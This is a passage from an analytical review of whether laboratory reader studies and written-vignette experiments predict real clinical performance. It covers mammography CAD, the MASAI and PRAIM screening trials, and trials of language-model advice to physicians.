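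Selection also complicates the argument about thresholds. Australian standards encourage low recall rates, so Soh and colleagues considered whether readers had been stricter in the clinic than in the test. They doubted this because a more lenient threshold in the test should also have lowered specificity, and specificity was not lower. But their sets contained unusually many false alarms. In the clinic, the readers had recalled 20 of the 180 healthy women, or 11%, whereas the first reader in English screening recalled about 5% of all women, according to figures in *Interobserver variability of recall decisions between mammography readers*.

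Suppose readers normally recall 5% of healthy women and would recall half of those again on a second reading. To keep the overall rate at 5%, they must also recall about 2.6% of the women they first cleared. In a set of healthy women with 20 first recalled and 160 first cleared, a second reading would then produce about 14 false alarms instead of 20, and specificity would rise from 89% to 92%. If readers also recalled women more readily on the second reading, specificity could fall by 3 points and still match the clinical figure.

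The choice of cases probably also lowered the measured agreement. The researchers included up to 30 of the 200 cases because the reader had made a mistake on them, and people are less likely to repeat a mistake than a correct decision. This did not lower the baseline, because the researchers had not chosen cases by the baseline readers' mistakes. Clinical and test readings may therefore agree even more closely, relative to the baseline, than 0.72 and 0.77 suggest.

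Evans and colleagues' experiment, which inserted mammograms into routine screening, is better evidence that sensitivity can be higher in a laboratory. The radiologists' past decisions did not determine which cancers were in the set, so regression to the mean is unlikely to explain the difference. But cancer was much more common in that laboratory test than in Soh and colleagues' sets, so the difference may mostly reflect prevalence.

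### Verification of the women recalled in the clinic

In Gur and colleagues' experiment, a related problem may have biased the comparison in favour of the clinic. A woman whom a radiologist recalls gets more tests, which will probably reveal any cancer, but a woman who is cleared usually gets no further tests at the time, so a missed cancer may go undiscovered. Begg and McNeil (1988) list this incomplete verification among the biases that can affect studies of radiological tests.

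Suppose 100 women have cancer, and a radiologist has an 80% chance of finding each cancer in either setting. The radiologist recalls 80 of the women in the clinic. If doctors never discover the other 20 cancers, researchers who look for confirmed cancers will find only those 80. The radiologist's sensitivity will then appear to be 100% in the clinic but 80% in the laboratory, where the radiologist will catch 64 of the 80.

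If doctors later discover half of the 20 missed cancers, the set will contain 90 cancers. Clinical sensitivity is then 80/90, or 89%, but laboratory sensitivity is still 80%. The radiologist appears 9 points worse in the laboratory despite performing equally well in both settings. The ten cancers still undiscovered count as healthy cases, so any that the radiologist correctly identifies in the laboratory count as false alarms.

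This problem also affects mammograms that the nine radiologists had not read in the clinic, because somebody else's clinical reading determined which women had more tests. The size of the bias depends on how long researchers followed the women who were not recalled and how many missed cancers they included. Longer follow-up finds more of the missed cancers, but including too many of them creates the opposite bias, as in Soh and colleagues' sets.

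Fixing the mix of cases can also make radiologists look too similar in the clinic. If every radiologist's set contained nine cancers they had caught and one they had missed, all of them would have a clinical sensitivity of 90%, however much they differed in skill. Their laboratory results would still vary, if only by chance. Smaller differences between radiologists in the clinic than in the laboratory are therefore good evidence of a laboratory effect only if researchers did not choose cases based on the radiologists' own clinical decisions.

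### Do the best test readers do best in the clinic?

Even if accuracy differs between settings, a test could still show which doctors are better. Miglioretti, Ichikawa and colleagues (2017) examined this with 83 American radiologists in *Correlation Between Screening Mammography Interpretive Performance on a Test Set*. Each radiologist read a test set of 109 mammograms, and 48 of them later read another set of 110. The researchers compared these results with the radiologists' records in routine screening, which for most covered thousands of mammograms.

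Across all the test sets, radiologists who did well on the test were hardly more likely to do well in the clinic. The rank correlation was 0.15 for sensitivity and 0.14 for specificity, and neither was statistically significant. The correlations were higher, at 0.46 and 0.24, for test sets with 15 cancers that were relatively hard to detect, and close to zero for sets with 30 cancers.

Chance alone would keep the correlation for sensitivity well below 1. If a radiologist with a true sensitivity of 80% reads 15 cancers on the test, the measured sensitivity has a standard error of about 10 percentage points. The clinical figures are also imprecise, since radiologists had an average of only 26 cancers in their records for the main comparison. If true sensitivity varies among radiologists with a standard deviation of 7 points, the expected correlation is about 0.4, even if the test and the clinical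 records measure exactly the same skill.

Tests with more cancers should have measured sensitivity more precisely, so chance does not explain why they showed weaker correlations. Miglioretti and colleagues say it is unclear why lower prevalence would improve the correlation. Relatively few radiologists took each test, so the pattern may not be reliable. Miglioretti and colleagues also review earlier studies, which found moderate correlations at best and differed on which measures were correlated. Rutter and Taplin, for example, found a correlation of 0.41 for specificity among 27 radiologists but none for sensitivity.

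Miglioretti and colleagues also compared the test results with the original clinical readings of the same mammograms, although other radiologists had made 80% of those readings. Sensitivity was very similar, at 72–83% in the tests and 73–83% in the clinic, but specificity was higher in the tests (62–69%) than in the clinic (47–62%). Agarwal and colleagues' radiologists performed about as well as those who had originally read the same chest X-rays.

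Regression to the mean could account for this difference. The radiologists' average specificity in routine screening was 91%, so the test sets, with a clinical specificity of 47–62%, contained far more false alarms than usual. Another radiologist reading those mammograms is likely to clear some of the healthy women whom the first one recalled. The difference could also have arisen because viewing digitised films on a personal computer made harmless abnormalities less conspicuous, as Miglioretti and colleagues suggest.

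### Written cases compared with real visits

The same question arises for vignettes, which many experiments on AI advice use instead of images. A doctor who writes down the right treatment for an imaginary patient may do something else in a busy clinic. Health researchers call this difference between knowledge and practice the know-do gap. It can arise because clinicians are short of time, lack equipment or expect the patient to refuse an expensive test.

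Researchers can measure what clinicians do by sending them standardised patients, who are trained actors. According to *Quality of care*, the actors visit without warning, describe the symptoms of a simulated condition and then complete a checklist of what the clinician did. *Large-Scale Evaluation of Quality of Care in 6 Countries* points out that openly watching clinicians can change how they behave (the Hawthorne effect). Standardised patients avoid this because the clinician believes the visit is real, but they cannot simulate some conditions, such as those with a visible wound or an abnormal scan.

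John Peabody and his colleagues used standardised patients, who are actors trained to pose as patients, to test vignettes in an outpatient clinic for adults. According to *Vignette Research Methodology*, they found that vignettes came closer than medical records to the quality of care that the actors had observed. This is good evidence that vignettes measure quality better than records do. But records are easy to improve on, because a doctor who asks about chest pain but doesn't write down the answer gets no credit for asking. If the actors observed 75% of the recommended steps, for example, a vignette score of 85% would be closer than a record score of 60%, but it would still overstate the quality of care by 10 points.

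Evidence about routine care also may not apply to the complicated cases that researchers often choose for experiments with AI. *Assessing Complex Emergency Management with Clinical Case-Vignettes* notes that earlier researchers had validated vignettes for tasks such as screening and diagnosis, but not for complex management. Sivaraman and colleagues' sepsis vignettes are closer to complex management.

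*The Agreement Between Virtual Patient and Unannounced Standardized Patient Assessments* reports a less favourable comparison from cities in seven Chinese provinces. Actors made 720 unannounced visits to primary care clinicians. At least a week later, the same clinicians were supposed to treat a virtual patient with the same condition on a computer. The researchers scored both performances and could pair the two scores in 146 cases.

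They used the concordance correlation coefficient, which is 1 if the two scores are always identical and about 0 if they are unrelated. It was 0.37 for taking a history, 0.27 for physical examination and −0.03 for laboratory tests and imaging. A clinician's score for ordering tests for the virtual patient therefore gave essentially no indication of the same clinician's score with the actor.

The know-do gap is one possible explanation, particularly for tests, since ordering one on a computer costs the patient nothing. But the coefficient falls if clinicians' rankings change or if one format gives everyone higher scores, and these have different implications. A clinician might also treat two actors with the same symptoms differently. The study had no repeat visits, so it has no baseline like Soh and colleagues' 0.77 to show how much agreement to expect. The researchers could match only a fifth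 of the visits, and the clinicians in those visits may not have been typical.

Vignettes that poorly predict what each clinician does can still give a fair average for a group, because the errors for individuals may cancel out. That average may be enough to compare two hospitals. But an AI experiment measures a change in decisions, and the know-do gap can distort that measurement in either direction. A vignette question about which tests to order may remind a doctor of one they would forget in a clinic, which leaves less for an AI reminder to add. A doctor can also accept an AI's suggestion in a vignette without finding time for the test or persuading the patient to have it, so the suggestion may appear to change more decisions than it would in practice.

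## AI in breast screening, from reader studies to randomised trials

Breast screening is a good field for checking laboratory predictions against practice because programmes examine hundreds of thousands of women, and follow-up shows which of them were later found to have cancer. Radiologists have also used two generations of software. Reader studies supported both, but large comparisons in practice found no gain in accuracy from the first and have so far mostly favoured the second.

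### Computer-aided detection

Computer-aided detection (CAD), the older software, marks suspicious areas on a mammogram, and the radiologist decides whether each mark matters. The FDA approved it for mammography in 1998, after promising results on test sets.

*Comparison of standard and double reading and computer-aided detection* describes a typical reader study. Nineteen radiologists read 120 past mammograms that the screening programme had originally reported as normal. Thirty-one of the women had an interval cancer, meaning one diagnosed between screening rounds. With computer-aided detection, the radiologists' sensitivity rose from 32% to 42%, and 17 of the 19 improved. But the share of healthy women they recalled also rose, from 17% to 24%, with an increase for all 19 radiologists.

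A later experiment, *Who could benefit the most from using a computer-aided detection system*, found a smaller gain. Seven breast radiologists and 13 trainees read 100 selected mammograms, 30 of them with cancer. CAD raised sensitivity from 81% to 84% among the radiologists and from 75% to 78% among the trainees.

The first large study of computer-aided detection (CAD) in practice was less encouraging. MDedge's *Computer-Aided Detection Cut Mammogram Accuracy* reported that Joshua Fenton and his associates examined results for more than 222,000 women at 43 American facilities. At the seven facilities that adopted CAD between 1998 and 2002, specificity then fell from 90.2% to 87.2% and the biopsy rate rose by about 20%. Sensitivity rose from 80.4% to 84.0%, a difference that could easily be due to chance, and the number of cancers found per 1,000 mammograms hardly changed (4.15 before and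 4.20 after). Only 156 women with cancer had mammograms read with CAD, so these data could not rule out a useful gain in sensitivity.

Later studies used larger datasets. NEJM Clinician summarises an analysis of 1.6 million mammograms from 90 centres between 1998 and 2006. At centres that adopted CAD, sensitivity did not change and specificity fell only from 91.9% to 91.4%. In another dataset, 271 American radiologists read about 496,000 digital mammograms with CAD and 130,000 without it between 2003 and 2009. They found 4.1 cancers per 1,000 mammograms either way.

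| | Sensitivity without and with CAD | Specificity without and with CAD |
|---|---|---|
| Experiment with 19 radiologists | 32% and 42% | 83% and 76% |
| Seven US facilities, before and after adoption | 80.4% and 84.0% | 90.2% and 87.2% |
| US practice, 2003–2009 | 87.3% and 85.3% | 91.4% and 91.6% |

CAD was not randomly assigned in any of these practice data, and radiologists may have used it more for difficult mammograms. Of the 271 radiologists, 107 read mammograms both with and without CAD, and their sensitivity was significantly lower with it (83.3%) than without it (89.6%). This is a subgroup result, however, and most of the 107 used CAD for nearly all their mammograms, so the figure without CAD is based on far fewer readings.

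### Why the laboratory gain disappeared

One explanation is that CAD produced too many false marks. In the experiment with 19 radiologists, it placed an average of 2.8 marks on each case and marked the mammograms of 73 of the 89 healthy women. At that rate, 1,000 screening mammograms would carry about 2,800 marks. If one of those marks showed a cancer that the radiologist would otherwise miss, the radiologist would have to act on it and dismiss nearly all the others.

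Radiologists who dismiss thousands of marks may also dismiss the useful one. This would explain why sensitivity did not rise between 2003 and 2009, but not why specificity fell in the earlier data, since ignoring the marks would have left both figures unchanged.

A lower recall threshold fits the earlier data better. If a radiologist started with the seven facilities' unaided figures and lowered the threshold until specificity fell to 87.2%, the normal model of suspicion used above predicts a sensitivity of about 84%, which is what the facilities reached after adopting CAD. The same calculation for the 19 radiologists in the experiment predicts a sensitivity of 41.5%, and they reached 42.1%. Their improvement may therefore have come almost entirely from recalling more women, which they could have done without software.

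On this reading, the experiment predicted the first results in practice, but the emphasis on sensitivity misled people. In a set where a quarter of the women have cancer, gaining ten points of sensitivity seems worth losing seven points of specificity. In screening, where about 5 women in 1,000 have cancer, the same change would find one more cancer and raise about 140 more false alarms for every 2,000 women screened.

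With CAD, specificity fell by 3 points in the earliest data, by half a point in the 1998–2006 data, and not at all after 2003. Radiologists may have learned to discount the CAD marks, although each comparison involved different facilities. The evidence for learning within a facility is weak. In the earliest data, the effect of CAD did not change detectably over time, and in the latest data, excluding each radiologist's first year with CAD made no difference.

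Radiologists may also have relied on CAD to find cancers and missed those it left unmarked, as happened in the experiments with planted errors. That could explain why the 107 radiologists who read mammograms both with and without CAD had lower sensitivity when using it.

Payment probably explains how CAD spread, but not why it failed. Medicare, the US public insurer for older people, increased its payment for CAD in 2002. Radiologists used CAD for fewer than 5% of American screening mammograms in 2001, but for 74% of those in the Medicare population by 2008. Insurers paid for each mammogram read with CAD, whether or not its marks improved the reading. Clinics therefore had a financial incentive, absent in experiments, to keep using CAD even after their radiologists had started ignoring it.

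### Reader studies of current AI

Newer products use neural networks that learn to recognise cancer from large collections of mammograms. These products usually score each examination as well as marking suspicious areas. *Artificial intelligence in mammography*, a systematic review, includes one of the best-known reader studies, by Rodríguez-Ruiz and colleagues (2019), in which radiologists read 240 examinations with and without AI. The AI raised their AUC by 0.02 (p = 0.002).

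*ESR Essentials*, a set of recommendations from the European Society of Breast Imaging, gives fuller figures for what appears to be the same experiment. With AI, the radiologists' AUC rose from 0.87 to 0.89, their sensitivity from 83% to 86% and their specificity from 77% to 79%. Unlike the 19 radiologists with CAD, these readers improved in both sensitivity and specificity, so a change in threshold cannot explain the result. They took about the same time per case with AI as without it.

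An unaided specificity of 77% is far below that of screening practice, though. It would mean about 230 false alarms per 1,000 healthy women, whereas Swedish radiologists raise about 15. A 2-point gain in specificity removes 20 false alarms per 1,000 healthy women, more than the Swedish programme has in total.

*Evaluation of an artificial intelligence support system for breast cancer screening* (Bao, Shen and colleagues, 2022) reported a larger effect from a more enriched set. Of its 643 mammograms, 62% showed cancer, roughly a hundred times the share in screening. About half of the 71 radiologists worked with AI, and their average AUC was 0.91, compared with 0.84 for the rest, who worked without it. Some of this gap could come from differences in skill between the two groups. The researchers' affiliations include Yizhun, an AI company.

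Reader studies still commonly use small sets of cases enriched with cancers. In a 2026 Japanese experiment, *Evaluation of the Applicability of an Overseas-Trained Artificial Intelligence System*, the researchers chose 40 representative cases for their readers, 21 of them malignant.

The choice of comparison also affects how well AI appears to perform. According to *ESR Essentials*, a review of 16 studies found that AI working alone had a higher pooled AUC than radiologists in reader studies of ordinary mammograms (0.87 versus 0.81). When researchers compared AI with radiologists' original decisions on consecutive screening examinations, it did about as well as the radiologists. Radiologists had more information in the clinic than in most reader studies. However, researchers who rely on clinical decisions may never learn about cancers that only the AI flagged.

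### MASAI

MASAI (Mammography Screening with Artificial Intelligence) is a randomised trial within Sweden's national screening programme. When its final results appeared in early 2026, AuntMinnieEurope's *AI-mammography finds more interval cancers, cuts workload* described the trial as the only randomised trial of AI-supported mammography screening to have reported results.

Between April 2021 and December 2022, the researchers randomly assigned 105,934 women to AI-supported screening or to standard double reading, in which two radiologists read every mammogram. They excluded 19 from the analysis. The women attended four sites in southwest Sweden, according to *Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer* (2025), an earlier report from the trial.

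The AI gave each examination a risk score, which determined whether one radiologist or two read it, and marked suspicious areas for the radiologists. About 90% of examinations went to a single radiologist, according to *Over-detection and over-surveillance in breast screening*.

*Augmentation or erosion?* gives the trial's interim results for the first 80,033 women, with 6.1 cancers detected per 1,000 in the AI group and 5.1 in the control group (p = 0.052). *Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography*, a 2026 review, reports rates of 6.4 and 5.0 for all the women in the trial. Screening with AI detected 29% more cancers (95% confidence interval 9% to 51%), and radiologists did 44% fewer readings.

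A higher detection rate does not by itself establish a benefit, because screening might be detecting additional cancers that would never have caused symptoms (overdiagnosis). The final analysis therefore concerns interval cancers, since a better screening test should leave fewer of them.

*Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reports rates of interval cancer, meaning cancer diagnosed between screening rounds or within two years of the last scheduled screening. The rate was 1.55 per 1,000 women in the AI group and 1.76 in the control group, a ratio of 0.88 (95% confidence interval 0.65 to 1.18).

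MASAI was a non-inferiority trial, which tests whether a new method is not much worse than the old one. The researchers set the margin at 20%, meaning they would accept the AI workflow if the data ruled out an increase in interval cancers of more than 20%. The upper limit of 1.18 is just inside this margin. The result is compatible with anything from a reduction of about a third to an increase of 18%.

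Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening* described the result as "fewer missed cancer cases", based on 82 interval cancers with AI and 93 without. This difference could easily be due to chance (p = 0.41). The AI group also had fewer invasive interval cancers (75 vs 89) and fewer large ones (38 vs 48), but Gommers and colleagues report these differences only descriptively.

Sensitivity was significantly higher with AI than without it (80.5% compared with 73.8%, p = 0.031), and specificity was 98.5% in both groups. The improvement was consistent across age groups and levels of breast density. Sensitivity improved for invasive cancers but not for in situ cancers, which have not spread into surrounding tissue.

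In MASAI, sensitivity is the number of cancers found at screening divided by that number plus the interval cancers. The published figures imply about 338 cancers found at screening in the AI group and 262 in the control group:

338 / (338 + 82) = 80.5%

262 / (262 + 93) = 73.8%

If the AI group had also had 93 interval cancers, its sensitivity would still have been 338 / 431, or 78.4%. More than two thirds of the improvement therefore comes from finding more cancers at screening. Radiologists found 76 more cancers with AI, but the AI group had only 11 fewer interval cancers. Since randomisation should have meant that both groups started with similar numbers of cancers, most of the additional ones were probably either cancers that the next screening would have found or cases of overdiagnosis.

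In a position paper, *European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening*, an expert panel favours the first explanation, because most of the additional cancers were small and invasive and had not reached the lymph nodes. Finding such cancers early is valuable if they would have grown. But cancers that would never have caused symptoms are also likely to be small and confined to the breast, so these features cannot show which explanation is right. Comparing the two groups at their next screening would be more informative. If AI mainly finds cancers earlier, radiologists should find fewer in the AI group at that screening.

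### PRAIM

The German PRAIM study is more than four times as large as MASAI, but it was not randomised. *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening* (Eisemann, Bunk and colleagues, 2025) covers 461,818 women screened by 119 radiologists at 12 sites. Two radiologists read each examination, and each could choose whether to use a viewer with AI. The AI group consisted of the 260,739 women for whom at least one radiologist used the AI viewer, and for 59% of them only one did.

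The product, Vara MG, comes from the German company Vara, which employed some of the researchers. It labels the least suspicious examinations "normal" (57% of the total in PRAIM). It also has a "safety net" for the most suspicious 1.5%. The radiologist first reads these without marks, and the software shows an alert only if the radiologist is about to report one as normal.

Radiologists saw this alert in 2,233 examinations in the AI group and changed their assessment in 1,077. Doctors then diagnosed cancer in 204 of these women. That is about one cancer for every 11 alerts, whereas CAD users looked through thousands of marks for each cancer they would otherwise have missed.

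Eisemann and colleagues reported 6.7 cancers per 1,000 women with AI and 5.7 without it, an increase of 17.6% (95% confidence interval 5.7% to 30.8%). The recall rate was 37.4 per 1,000 with AI and 38.3 without it, but this difference was not significant.

These are adjusted figures, and the adjustment made a great deal of difference.

| | Unadjusted, AI and control | Adjusted, AI and control |
|---|---|---|
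| Cancers detected per 1,000 | 6.4 and 6.0 | 6.7 and 5.7 |
| Recalls per 1,000 | 44.5 and 38.4 | 37.4 and 38.3 |
| Share of recalled women with cancer | 14.5% and 15.6% | 17.9% and 14.9% |

Radiologists could see the "normal" label in the list of examinations before they chose a viewer. Some read the examinations labelled normal in the AI viewer, then switched to their usual software for the rest, because it had better tools for examining suspicious areas and made discussions with colleagues easier. As a result, examinations with a higher chance of cancer tended to end up in the control group, and the researchers had to adjust for this.

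The published counts allow a rough estimate of the size of this problem. Among examinations not labelled normal, radiologists found 15.7 cancers per 1,000 in the AI group and 12.5 in the control group. Among those labelled normal, they found 0.1 per 1,000 in the AI group and 0.2 in the control group. If both groups had the same share of normal labels, the case-mix formula would give about 6.9 cancers per 1,000 in the AI group and 5.6 in the control group. The increase with AI would then be 23%, compared with 8% in the unadjusted data.

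Eisemann and colleagues also adjusted for which radiologists had read the examination. For each examination, they estimated the probability e that it would be in the AI group, given the radiologists and the label. They used overlap weighting, which gives a weight of 1 − e to examinations in the AI group and e to those in the control group. If a pair of radiologists nearly always used AI, so that e was 0.95, each of their AI examinations would have a weight of only 0.05. The result therefore depends mostly on radiologists who used both viewers, and may not apply to those who always or never chose AI.

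The adjustment works only if it includes everything that affected both the choice of viewer and the chance of finding cancer. It accounts for whether the AI had labelled an examination normal, but not for what the radiologist thought of the image. If a radiologist opened an examination in the AI viewer, saw an obvious tumour and switched to the usual software to report it, that cancer would count for the control group, and the comparison would underestimate the benefit of AI. If radiologists turned to AI when they were unsure about a subtle abnormality, the comparison could overestimate the benefit.

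Eisemann and colleagues tested for remaining bias by repeating the analysis with a placebo in place of AI, which should have had no effect. The estimated effect was 0.8%, with a confidence interval from −9.9% to 11.6%. This makes a large bias unlikely but does not rule out a moderate one. If a bias of 10% remained, the true increase in detection would be about 7% instead of 17.6%. The researchers also had to change their analysis plan during the study, after learning how radiologists were using the viewer. They chose the new method by testing several on simulated data, and other reasonable methods gave similar results.

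The 204 cancers found after a safety-net alert are useful evidence because they do not depend on the control group. They amount to 0.8 per 1,000 women, close to the adjusted difference of 1.0. Eisemann and colleagues say radiologists would otherwise have missed these cancers. That claim may be too strong, since the second radiologist could have caught some of them, and radiologists who expect an alert may read less carefully the first time.

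PRAIM also cannot yet show how many of the additional cancers were harmful, because it has not reported interval cancers. More than half of the increase came from ductal carcinoma in situ, an early form of breast cancer that is confined to the milk ducts and may never become invasive. Its detection rate rose from 0.8 to 1.4 per 1,000 women. The detection rate for invasive cancers rose from 4.8 to 5.2 per 1,000, an increase that was not statistically significant.

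### Testing advice and testing a workflow

A reader study compares one person's decisions with and without AI. MASAI and PRAIM tested something different, so they do not confirm the reader studies. MASAI, for example, compared two ways of organising a screening programme.

Suppose one unaided radiologist has sensitivity u, one radiologist with AI has sensitivity a, and two unaided radiologists together have sensitivity t. A reader study measures a − u. A trial that replaces double reading with one radiologist and AI measures

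a − t = (a − u) − (t − u).

The last term is the second radiologist's contribution. If that is 5 points and AI raises one radiologist's sensitivity by 3 points, as in the experiment described in *ESR Essentials*, sensitivity would be 2 points lower under the new workflow. For the workflow to gain 6.7 points, as in MASAI, AI would have to add 11.7 points. A trial could therefore find no difference even if the AI's advice were very useful.

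MASAI is more complicated because two radiologists still read the examinations with the highest risk scores. This may have kept much of the benefit of a second reader while removing most of the second reader's work. Radiologists may also have read more carefully because they had fewer examinations to read. A high risk score could have lowered their threshold for recall, much as higher prevalence does in an experiment. Any combination of these changes and the marks on the images could explain the improvement, and the trial cannot separate their effects.

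Other prospective studies tested different arrangements. In the Swedish ScreenTrustCAD study, replacing one of the two radiologists with AI led to 4% more detected cancers. *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening* explains that the radiologists did not see the AI's output when they read the images. Better judgment by an individual reader therefore cannot explain the increase. In AI-STREAM, a Korean study, single radiologists worked with AI support, which is much closer to a reader study.

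| Study | With AI | Without AI | Cancers detected |
|---|---|---|---|
| MASAI | One radiologist for about 90% of examinations, two for the rest | Two radiologists | 6.4 and 5.0 per 1,000 |
| PRAIM | Two radiologists, one or both with AI | Two radiologists | 6.7 and 5.7 per 1,000 (adjusted) |
| ScreenTrustCAD | One radiologist, plus AI as a separate reader | Two radiologists | 4% more with AI |
| AI-STREAM | One radiologist with AI | One radiologist | 5.70 and 5.01 per 1,000 |

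*Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography* pools MASAI, ScreenTrustCAD and AI-STREAM and finds a 13% increase in detection (confidence interval −17% to 55%). The review advises against using this figure because the studies were designed to answer different questions. *Prospective evaluation of artificial intelligence integration into breast cancer screening* (GEMINI), a British study from March 2026, likewise argues that the benefit depends on the AI tool and its place in the screening process.

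Results can also change when the same software moves to a new setting. *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening* (2026) tested Google's system on about 116,000 past mammograms from the British screening programme. The system's sensitivity was 54%, compared with 44% for the first radiologist. When it was then run at 12 sites without affecting patients' care, its scores had shifted enough to require new thresholds. Both sensitivities are low partly because the study counted cancers found up to 39 months after the mammogram, so these figures are not comparable with MASAI's.

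*Single reading with computer-aided detection for screening mammography* (2008), a trial with 31,057 women, also tested a workflow, asking whether one reader with CAD could match two readers. The American data came from comparing mammograms read with and without CAD, mostly in a system where one radiologist reads each examination. The difference between CAD's failure there and MASAI's success therefore reflects a change in workflow as well as in software. An American clinic that adds AI for its single readers would not be copying MASAI, because it has no second reading to reassign. AI-STREAM is a closer guide for such a clinic, although its radiologists worked in a different national programme and the researchers did not randomly assign women to AI.

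## Language-model advice in written cases and in working clinics

Large language models, such as those behind ChatGPT, can comment on almost any medical problem that a clinician describes in writing. This makes them easy to test on written cases, and most trials with physicians have used a handful of such cases. Trials with real patients are much rarer. *Deep learning and generative AI for medical imaging and clinical decision support* cites a synthesis that screened 4,609 papers from 2022 to 2025 and found only 19 prospective randomised trials. Two large studies in a network of Kenyan clinics now allow an imperfect comparison with practice.

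### What a written case leaves out

By the time a participant reads a vignette, someone else has questioned the patient, chosen the relevant facts and put them in order. For example, a vignette might read:

A 58-year-old woman has had back pain and fatigue for three months. Blood tests show anaemia, poor kidney function and a high calcium level.

A physician or model that recognizes this pattern will suggest multiple myeloma. In a clinic, the same woman may ask for more painkillers, talk about a sore knee and a cough, and mention her fatigue only if the doctor asks about it. The doctor has to notice that the fatigue matters and order the right blood tests. The model receives only what the doctor types, and a note about back pain and a repeat prescription contains little that points to cancer.

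Suppose doctors who have all the facts recognise the disease 70% of the time without the model and 95% of the time with it. A vignette experiment will show a gain of 25 percentage points. But if doctors collect the necessary facts in only 40% of visits, they will recognise the disease in 28% of patients without the model and 38% with it, a gain of 10 points.

The model could also help more in the clinic than in the experiment. If it reminds doctors to ask about fatigue and order the tests, so that they collect the facts in 70% of visits, they will recognise the disease in about 67% of patients, a gain of 39 points. A vignette that supplies the test results cannot measure this kind of help. The earlier comparisons of vignettes with visits by actors did not involve AI.

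### Models that had to ask for information

Hager, Jungmann and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluation and mitigation of the limitations of large language models*, tested models that had to collect information themselves. They used the records of 2,400 patients who had come to an American emergency department with abdominal pain. Each patient had one of four conditions: appendicitis, or inflammation of the gallbladder, the pancreas or pouches in the bowel wall. The model first received the patient's history, then had to request examinations, laboratory tests and scans until it was ready to give a diagnosis.

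| Model | Correct with all information supplied | Correct when requesting information |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 Chat | 58.8% | 45.5% |
| OASST | 67.8% | 54.9% |
| WizardLM | 65.1% | 53.9% |

Accuracy fell by 11 to 13 points for the same patients. The models often made a diagnosis without requesting tests that guidelines recommend. WizardLM, for example, asked for a physical examination in only 64% of cases.

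The selection and order of facts also mattered when the models were given all the information. Reordering the examination, laboratory results and scans changed one model's accuracy for pancreatitis by up to 18 points. Models were often more accurate with less information. Llama 2 Chat's accuracy for pancreatitis rose by 21.6 points when it received only the history and laboratory results. A vignette writer who leaves out unhelpful results may therefore be making the model's task easier.

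Four hospital doctors diagnosed 80 of the cases with all the information supplied, and the models' average accuracy was 16 to 25 percentage points below theirs. The doctors did not do the version in which they had to request information, so it is unclear how much their accuracy would have fallen. Even in that version, another doctor had already taken the history and radiologists had described the scans.

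These results are now mainly of historical interest. All the models were versions of Llama 2, an open model from Meta, because data-protection rules prevented the researchers from sending the records to companies such as OpenAI. Some of the failures were basic, such as not recognising that a laboratory value was outside the normal range printed next to it. According to *Artificial Intelligence in Healthcare*, a 2026 review, newer models are better at listing possible diagnoses.

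A more recent test still found a large difference between early and late stages of a case. Medical Economics reports that researchers at Mass General Brigham, an American hospital group, took 21 models through 29 vignettes step by step. With complete information, the models gave the correct final diagnosis more than 90% of the time. But they failed to produce an appropriate list of possible diagnoses more than 80% of the time. The two tasks were scored differently, so the gap between these figures does not measure how much accuracy falls when information is missing.

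### Randomised trials with written cases

In the best-known trial with physicians, *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning* (2024), Goh, Gallo and colleagues gave 50 American physicians an hour each to work through up to six cases. Of these physicians, 26 were fully trained and 24 were still in training. All of them could use conventional resources such as Google and medical reference sites, and half could also use OpenAI's GPT-4.

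For each case, participants listed three possible diagnoses, the findings for and against each, a final diagnosis and up to three next steps. Graders who did not know each participant's group awarded up to 15 points for the possible diagnoses and the findings, but only 2 for the final diagnosis. The score therefore mostly measured how well physicians set out their reasoning, which may not determine what happens to a patient.

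The median score was 76% with GPT-4 and 74% without it, an adjusted difference of 2 percentage points (95% confidence interval −4 to 8). *Augmentation or erosion?* points out that this interval rules out a large benefit but not a modest one.

GPT-4 alone had a median score of 92%. This comparison was less precise because it used only three runs through the same six cases, and the model's advantage over physicians without it could have been anywhere from 2 to 30 points. The researchers had also refined their prompts for the model, while physicians had to write their own. Still, GPT-4 could clearly produce better answers than most participants submitted. Physicians with access to GPT-4 may have scored lower than the model alone because they wrote poor prompts, held on to a first impression or rejected correct suggestions, but the trial did not test any of these explanations.

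Another trial with GPT-4 had a better result. According to *Calibrated Reliance on Large Language Models for Personalized Surgical Care*, a 2026 review, 92 physicians worked through five vignettes about managing patients. Those with GPT-4 scored 6.5 points higher (95% confidence interval 2.7 to 10.2) but took about two minutes longer per case. The results of the two trials are compatible, because a true gain of 5 points falls within both intervals.

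*From Tool to Teammate* (Everett and colleagues, 2026) tested whether a different way of working with the model would help. The researchers built a custom version of GPT-4 so that physicians would not have to work out how to ask it for advice. The physician and the model each made a separate assessment of the case. The model then summarized where they agreed and disagreed, and commented on both assessments. One group of physicians saw the model's assessment before making their own, and the other group made theirs first.

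The trial included 70 physicians, and graders scored their diagnostic reasoning in much the same way as in Goh and colleagues' trial. The Brighter Side of News' *Chatbots outperform doctors in diagnosing many diseases, study finds* reports 108 cases for the group that saw the model's assessment first and 146 for the other. Both groups scored higher than physicians with conventional resources.

This suggests that how physicians use a model can matter as much as whether they have access to it. But the trial changed several things at once, including the instructions to the model, the order of the opinions and the written summary, so it is unclear which helped. The model also started from a complete case. In a clinic, a physician would first have to collect the facts and enter them.

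### Planted errors and optional advice

*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, a trial published in *NEJM AI* in 2026, tested whether training protects physicians from wrong advice. According to NEJM Clinician, 44 physicians who had completed a 20-hour course on AI received six fictitious vignettes. They could choose whether to consult GPT-4o, a successor to GPT-4. The researchers randomly assigned them to receive either error-free suggestions or suggestions with planted, clinically significant errors.

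Physicians who received the flawed suggestions had significantly lower reasoning scores, so twenty hours of training did not fully protect them. Without an untrained group, the trial cannot show whether the training helped. Like the early experiments on images, it also had no group without AI, so it cannot separate the harm of bad advice from the benefit of good advice.

About 70% of participants consulted the model. If the flawed advice lowered the average score of all participants by 10 points, for example, and affected only those who saw it, their average score would have fallen by about 14 points. An experiment that required everyone to read the advice could therefore find a larger effect from the same errors.

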